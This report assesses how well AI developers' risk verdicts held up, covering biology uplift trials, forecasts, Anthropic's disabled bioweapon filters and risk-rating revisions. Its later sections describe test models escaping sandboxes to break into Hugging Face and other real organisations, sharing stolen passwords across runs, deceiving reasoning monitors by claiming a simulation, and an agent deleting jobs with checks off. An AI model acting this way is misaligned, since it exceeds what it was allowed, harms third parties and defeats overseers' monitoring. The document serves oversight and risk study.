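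Forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do with only the internet and no AI model, which accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9 log-odds error. The other 1.2 comes from expecting models to help, when the measured effect was slightly negative.

Virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but not on uplift. Their median forecasts imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply twice as likely. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard their own work is for beginners more than they misjudged how much a model helps. But the groups were small, so their ranking could partly be due to chance. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in just over 75% of the samples.

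### Novices working on a computer

Models helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one long computing task each, either with or without models. Across all the tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

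Better models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial, since both studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. An assessor who applied the factor of 4.16 to the laboratory would have predicted a success rate of

6.6% × 4.16 ≈ 27%,

which happens to be the forecasters' median, though they reached it from a different starting point. The actual rate was 5.2%.

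A novice answering a test question can copy a correct answer from the model and get full marks, but in a laboratory the novice has to turn that answer into weeks of correct actions. Even in on-screen tests, novices failed to get much of what the models knew, and models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the gap between novices with models and models alone exists because the models tested alone were newer, but novices also asked the wrong questions or rejected good advice.

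The control groups differ too. A model helps less if people have time to learn the same thing elsewhere. The laboratory participants had eight weeks to find other help, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. A video shows what healthy cells look like better than a written description does.

The computer study also has weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, the effect is large enough that these flaws are unlikely to explain all of it. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), similarly concludes from the two studies that uplift may be much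 larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

That boundary may move as software takes over more of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that made a robot assemble DNA. A person with such a robot needs less manual skill, but few novices have one.

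### Wrong advice and newer models

Some readers of the Active Site trial concluded that a lack of hands-on skill had stopped the novices, while others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. To find out, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what happened in the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing any laboratory work.

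By their last attempt, only 33 of the 77 people with access to AI models were using the right pieces, and 29 of those were also using a suitable method. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41%. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, which implied a rate of 21% and made laboratory skill seem to be the main obstacle. However, many of those 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

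Sixty people in this group had requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models' errors clearly contributed to the failures. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the trial's report, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

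Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it doesn't measure uplift. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two biology uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario, but both concern written plans rather than laboratory work.

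Laboratory trials have difficulty keeping up with new models. In an account published by METR (2026), an organiser of the Active Site trial notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. The organiser suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every new model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, and the organiser considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Cheaper tests are also becoming more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built on polished figures from papers may leave out the ambiguity of real laboratory work.

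### Estimates of epidemic risk

The last step in the inference is from laboratory success to an epidemic. The survey that underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists also asked about this step. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. If AI matched the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. That is 1.2 percentage points more, or at least

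0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200

additional expected deaths a year.

OpenAI's o3 met this condition in April 2025, but that does not show that the risk had risen to 1.5%. A conditional estimate combines the effect of an event with everything else that people assume would accompany it. The survey respondents, who mostly expected the event after 2030, were asked to imagine it happening by early 2026. They may have pictured AI advancing quickly in every respect, including its usefulness in a laboratory, whereas the actual event was a model getting a high score on a written test.

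Later in 2025, the 77 people who forecast the Active Site trial estimated the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists. This shows that the 1.5% figure had not become the accepted estimate of current risk. It doesn't prove that experts had abandoned that figure, because the two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions.

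Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what risk people would estimate if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without in a future trial. The median answer was 0.7%. Forecasters evidently regard such trials as relevant, but they don't expect a fivefold increase in laboratory success to lead to a fivefold increase in outbreaks.

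The change from 0.3% to 0.2% is small compared with the disagreement between individuals. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The people who had forecast the trial most accurately gave a lower median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after the results.

None of these estimates can be scored yet, because they concern 2028, and even then a single year will provide little evidence. A year without such an epidemic would favour an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only 1.01. By the rule of three, it would take 200 such years to rule out a constant risk of 1.5%. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, but only if investigators could establish that people had caused it, and they would still need to determine whether AI had helped.

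Safeguards further complicate the comparison because people who act on a warning can reduce the risk it describes. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

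### GPT-2

OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February it released only a small version, about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

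By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full model could write convincing text, as OpenAI had feared. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. But few people seem to have used it for deception, perhaps because they could already write false stories easily themselves. OpenAI had inferred a possible harm from the quality of the text without establishing who would want to use the model or what they would gain.

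This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. OpenAI gave no probability, so nobody can calculate an error. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller versions, although two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August. The fears also look less misplaced over a longer period. In May 2024, about five years after the original warning, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its much more capable later models, for example to write comments and articles. None of them appeared to have gained a substantially larger audience by using the models, which is a smaller effect than the warning suggested.

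### Overestimated harm or early warnings

These errors have two plausible explanations. Assessors may overestimate how much harm follows from a capability, or they may be right about the harm but expect it too soon. If they generally overestimate harm, a developer could reduce its estimates for future models too, but if they only expect harm too soon, the same reduction could be dangerous for the next model.

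Some of the evidence suggests that forecasters tend to overestimate for reasons that don't depend on the models of 2025 being weak. Forecasters of the Active Site trial overestimated how well even novices without AI would do, and better models won't correct that mistake. Hong and colleagues also point to a study showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science generally.

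The evidence for early warnings is more specific to AI. Many participants failed after getting wrong advice that newer models don't give. Participants with access to models also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. In the GPT-2 case, people eventually did what OpenAI had feared. Both explanations could be partly right, since a harm can arrive later and be smaller than expected.

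A new laboratory trial could help show whether the warnings were early. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If 2026 models raised the success rate to 20%, compared with 7% with the internet alone, a trial of the same size would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Detecting it would support the view that the warnings were early. A smaller improvement would be hard to interpret because, with 77 people and a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would produce results between about 1% and 13%. The trial therefore couldn't distinguish the 2026 forecast from the 2030 one.

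## Safeguards and test conditions that did not hold

To estimate harm, a developer also has to multiply the danger of an unprotected model by the chance that its safeguards fail. Testers usually estimate that chance by attacking the safeguards in ways they can think of, such as searching for prompts that get past a filter. These tests can miss other causes of failure, such as a filter that nobody switched on.

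Suppose that a share c of dangerous requests passes through a filter, and that the filter misses a share q of those. The share of dangerous requests that get an answer is then

(1 − c) + c × q

Suppose a company assumes that all dangerous requests go through its filter (c = 100%) and measures that 1% of those get past it (q = 1%). It then expects 1% of dangerous requests to succeed. If 5% actually reach the model by a route without a filter, about 6% succeed (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Making the filter ten times better lowers this only to 5.1%. More tests of the filter would give the company a more precise value of q but would not correct its assumption about c.

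### Anthropic's missing biology filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. The company said it manually vetted the users it exempted from them. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, had a section on universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the filters on almost any request. So Anthropic had considered both approved exceptions and deliberate attacks.

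Anthropic had not considered its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Its bioweapon filters were off there from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's scenarios.

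A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests, so anyone who checked the log would have found nothing wrong. The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. In the same month the gap closed, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate failure on these platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without biology filters for about two weeks.

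Anthropic then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything people had written on the platforms during the 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful with content that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

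The red-teaming conversations are the weakest part of this review. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's questions would have looked like ordinary work. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 of the 378 conversations is still compatible with problems in about 10% of the full set, or nearly 40 conversations.

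Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real risk, partly because most conversations were short. The company believes that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is plausible, but the average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, and someone could spread a project over many short conversations. The commentator Zvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a person stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

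Anthropic concluded from the gap that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely. Other failures it disclosed in the same report support this. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models, and nobody had noticed. Anthropic also tries to keep models' written reasoning out of the scoring process in training, because models might otherwise learn to hide their reasoning. More than once, it believed it had removed almost all the leaks of reasoning into scoring, then found more.

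### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a hacking test had left their environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so safety depended on the environment. OpenAI described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages through an internal server.

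That server had flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and models could use them to reach the internet. Models could also leave messages for each other on the server, so they shared discoveries and stolen passwords across separate test runs. Assessing one run at a time would have understated what the models could do together across many runs.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company received several warnings:

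| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models reach the internet through the server. Around this time, an internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that models have taken control of it, and take it offline |
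| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Models break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its models were probably responsible |

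OpenAI took 55 days from the first successful internet access to recognize what had happened at Hugging Face, although some of its staff had seen warning signs almost at once. Incident responders did not grasp how important the messages between models were, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and still let the test continue, so more alerts would not have solved this problem.

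### Intrusions in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in happened in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day.

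According to the instructions for these tests, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests, believed this. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so these models did not have to break out. One took several hundred rows of data from a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic had reached two victims by then, and neither had noticed anything.

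From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and tightened access to its most sensitive systems. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

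Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the runs, its chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Even a 10% sample would have found one only 47% of the time.

The July review was also incomplete. In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR to examine, it found more test runs with internet access and a fourth intrusion, which had happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from tests that Irregular had built, which is why The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*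 treats them as one supply-chain problem rather than four independent failures. A record of past errors should likewise count the open internet connection as one failure, although the models' behaviour once online was a separate problem.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which mostly described the real internet as part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with changed evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack even when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

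Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of it, but had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. In a later simulation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

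Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. An estimate that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards will be too low if the safeguards tend to miss the same actions. For example, two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same actions, which could happen if both rely on the model's account of its situation.

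### Later disclosures

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to ai.rud.is, models acted against real targets in ten of the runs (8%). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The failure was in assuming that the models would keep to the exercise, not in isolation, since AISI had given them internet access on purpose.

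Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* summarises further analysis that Anthropic and AISI published in October. Anthropic replayed the most serious run from one point onwards. Claude Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A good record with one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even in the same test environment. Kumari also mentions a similar incident with Meta's Muse Spark model.

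Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. This number includes failed attempts and many tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real harm. The total also depends heavily on how much companies test and what they count. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not otherwise complete the task, so a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

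Some of the new incidents did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. In July OpenAI had reported only a small number of further cases, which involved accounts on other services. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of models hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but a first scan can miss an incident, as Anthropic's did.

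### How long the failures lasted

The detection lags range from days to almost a year. The first lag is accurate only if Anthropic restored the filters soon after it discovered they were off.

| Failure | Start | Discovery | Lag | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filters off on Anthropic's feedback platforms | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | Unclear |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | Preparing transcripts for METR |
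| Earliest intrusion in Anthropic's July review | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | An alert at OpenAI, then comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| Unauthorised actions in AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | At most 10 days | AISI's own report |

Hugging Face was the first to find the break-in on its systems, at most five days after it began. In Anthropic's case, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which they happened.

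A long lag is especially risky when models are improving, because a gap that opens while they are fairly weak may remain when they are much more dangerous. The table leaves out undiscovered failures, so the typical lag could be longer than in these cases.

### The absence of a catastrophe

None of these failures caused a catastrophe, and the companies disclosed them voluntarily. Both facts count in the companies' favour, but they are weaker evidence about risk than they seem.

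The finding of no known misuse while the biology filters were off is only as reliable as the review behind it. If the review had a 50% chance of catching each serious case, there could have been as many as four, since it would miss all four 6% of the time. More importantly, the contractors probably didn't know the filters were off, so Anthropic can learn little from their behaviour about what would happen if an attacker discovered such a gap and exploited it.

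The test incidents caused harm, though far less than a catastrophe would. They also showed that the models could break into real organisations and that the test environments did not contain them. In BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that such incidents are preventable. He says OpenAI could have first asked the model to look for weaknesses in the environment, or had another AI system watch its output. If he is right, the companies can make this kind of failure much rarer, but they also overlooked precautions that an outsider considers fairly obvious.

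Voluntary disclosure is good evidence that a company is willing to report failures it knows about, but much weaker evidence that it finds them quickly. Zvi credits Anthropic for this willingness, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than one that never checked. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about gaps in its own safeguards, which could mean that rivals have fewer gaps or that they have not looked as hard.

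### Risks missing from the estimate

The errors in forecasts and test scores were wrong estimates. With the filter gap and the open internet connection, the assessors made no estimate because they had treated something as settled. Anthropic could have measured its models' knowledge of virology perfectly without learning that 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and a perfectly accurate hacking score would not have shown that the test computer was online.

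Such errors are also hard to include in a record of accuracy. An assessment that omits a failure implicitly gives it a probability of zero, so the signed error has no finite value. If an assessor excludes the case for this reason, the company's record will look better than it should. One solution is to count these cases separately, as the number of serious omissions per assessment that later came to light. Anthropic's later changes to its risk ratings partly reflect this kind of uncertainty. A safety margin can also include the chance that the whole argument is flawed.

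Listing more dangers helps only to some extent. In its August report, Anthropic listed eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argued that these covered the main ones. Zvi objects that ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out unlisted ones, particularly if the company designed its defences with those eight in mind. He is more open to the idea that assessors can list the obstacles to making a biological weapon. But the filter gap was in biology, and even a complete list of the steps in making a virus would not have included a wrong setting on a contractor platform.

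Companies can look for gaps by testing whole systems instead of single safeguards. A developer could take a harmless request that the filter should block, send it through every route people use to reach the model, and check that it is blocked and logged each time. If Anthropic had done this every week on its feedback platforms, it could have found the gap within days. For hacking tests, Anthropic now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, have the model try to escape under supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. These checks still depend on someone knowing that the route or environment exists.

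## Developers' risk verdicts and their later revisions

Companies regularly publish risk verdicts on new models but rarely say later that an old one was wrong. Anthropic did so in August 2026, when it changed a rating it had given in February. For most other verdicts, readers have to work out what the later evidence implies.

The table lists the main verdicts since early 2025. An error is positive if the company underestimated the danger.

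| Date | Verdict | Stated confidence | What came out later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro has reached an early warning for hacking, but not the risk tier | Later versions might reach the tier within months | "Might" fits any outcome | Can't be scored |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 needs stronger protections against biological misuse | Can't rule out the capability | A trial found no clear benefit to novices in the laboratory. The new filters were off for contractors | Capability: open. Safeguards: positive |
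| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent counts as "High" in biology | No definitive evidence | The same trial | Open |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex counts as "High" in cybersecurity | No definitive evidence | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July | Open |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic re-rated the February risk as low | Positive |
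| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk of sabotage by its models | Very low but not negligible | Models had attacked real systems during tests. The August rating was low | Not established |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from automated research | Very low | METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the verdict | None shown |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic reworded the threshold in May | Not comparable |
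| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra may have "Critical" hacking capabilities | Can't rule it out | – | Open |

### Verdicts of "cannot rule out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against biological misuse and tighter security for the model's parameters. It did so because it could not clearly rule out, as it had for every earlier model, that Claude Opus 4 could guide a novice to a biological weapon. It had not established that the model could do this.

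OpenAI gave similar reasons two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks with a browser and other tools, and again in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, which is one below "Critical". In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

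Google sets early warnings below its risk tiers, so a model can trigger a warning without reaching the tier. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the warning for hacking. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, triggered the warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

None of these verdicts predicts that harm will happen, so the absence of harm doesn't make them false alarms. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous should compare the cost of precautions, C, with the loss it expects if the capability is real and it does nothing, L. If p is the probability that the capability is real, and the precautions work, they are worth taking when

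p > C / L.

If the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a company should add them whenever the probability that a model has the dangerous capability is above 2%. If it adds them to ten models, each with a 10% chance of having the capability, it should expect about nine to lack it. Those nine shouldn't be counted as false alarms, because adding safeguards was the right decision given the company's estimates.

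A precautionary verdict can still be a mistake, for example if the evidence at the time was good enough to rule out the capability. But a verdict of "cannot rule out" that gives no probability is nearly impossible to refute, and a company could repeat it about every model.

Later evidence may do little to settle whether a risk verdict was right. The Active Site trial makes it less likely that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous in the way Anthropic feared, but it did not rule out a substantial benefit to novices. Its results also came out nine months after Anthropic had to decide.

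Anthropic has applied different burdens of proof to different risks. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, whereas similar doubts about biological risks had been enough for it to adopt stronger protections. As a partial precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage, although its policy required such an analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold.

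### An error corrected

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. The report assessed all of Anthropic's models and safeguards together. One category was known chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is that AI could help individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible".

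When Anthropic published its February risk report, it did not know that its biology filters were off on its human-feedback platforms. In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web reports. It now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low".

This revision corrects an error, because both ratings concern the same risk at the same date, and the fact that changed the rating was already true in February. Nobody can calculate the size of the error, because Anthropic has not published a definition of either label. If "low" meant a probability of 1%, Anthropic was wrong by a factor of ten if "very low" meant 0.1%, or a factor of two if it meant 0.5%.

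The correction also took time. Anthropic closed the gap in April, so its published rating stayed too low for about four more months.

### A margin widened

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents in hacking tests. The misalignment category covers models that act against their developers' intentions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by manipulating safety research. But Anthropic said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

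The new rating therefore doesn't imply that the February one was wrong. Anthropic's best estimate stayed about the same, but the company published a higher one as a safety margin in case its reasoning was flawed. Counting this change as a second error would make Anthropic's February judgement look worse than the evidence shows, and would discourage companies from adding such margins.

Given later findings, part of the increase may turn out to be a correction after all. One of the intrusions happened in January, before the February report, and in September Anthropic judged its models' behaviour more harshly.

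Anthropic's risk label also did not reflect an earlier rise in risk, and it stayed the same until August. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost the same verdict in February. METR (2026) reviewed that report and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. In April, Anthropic again chose "very low", but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. It had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions of it had actively tried to hide them.

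Anthropic also changed what the category covers. In February, it included catastrophes that begin with a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but according to Zvi, the August version excludes honest mistakes. The rating therefore rose even though the category had narrowed, and under the February definition it would have risen at least as much.

### The disputed case for "very low"

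Anthropic's August argument divides misalignment into the kind it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't stop.

Most of the estimates depend on the premise that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against their overseers without leaving signs the overseers would notice. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this premise were false.

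An example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the premise is false, and that the risk would then be 100 times as high. The expected risk is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

times the estimate that takes the premise for granted. A company could be 95% confident in its argument and still have good reason to raise its rating.

Some of the evidence for the premise comes from models' written reasoning, which is less reliable if it was exposed to the scoring process during training. Anthropic estimates that this happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

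Anthropic's argument also relies on monitoring, which it expects to catch a misaligned model in at least one of its many attempts. But ai.rud.is describes a case in which an employee's AI agent started more agents on a sensitive computing cluster, with permission checks switched off and no monitoring. The company noticed only after one of these agents had deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

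Zvi strongly disagrees that the arguments support "very low", and leans towards "medium". One objection is that Anthropic rates part of the total risk, from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately (for example by tampering with training data), as "low", and the total can't be lower than one of its parts. The objection holds if Anthropic uses the same scale for both, but without definitions readers can't check that.

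Anthropic's staff also disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The company had a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents review the misalignment section, and published the review. It describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, and criticises one section as more reassuring than the full record supports. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but, for lack of time, published the report without addressing them in more detail. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of other Claude models, but this one had seen more of the evidence than any outside reader of the public report.

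### Numbers behind a rating of "low"

For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic kept its rating of "low" with substantial uncertainty. Here it also published numbers, which is unusual. In Zvi's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. For one group, the ends of the range are

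0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500.

With ten such groups, the range becomes 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Zvi reports the same lowest and highest figures, so Anthropic may have assumed about ten groups. Anthropic considers 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, a high estimate. Zvi thinks even that is too low, particularly for accidental release.

A risk labeled "low" can still carry very large expected damage. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It also expects the weapons in this category to be at least ten times as destructive. A 0.2% annual chance of something ten times as bad as COVID-19 would carry twice the expected damage in Anthropic's example. These numbers appear to describe the whole threat, and Anthropic's models would account for only part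 of it.

### METR's review of the verdict on automated research

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The concern is that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to produce much more dangerous AI before anyone is ready for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

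METR nevertheless agreed with the verdict because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so in months of public use. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Scoring only the final verdict would therefore count this assessment as a success and overlook the weakness in its method.

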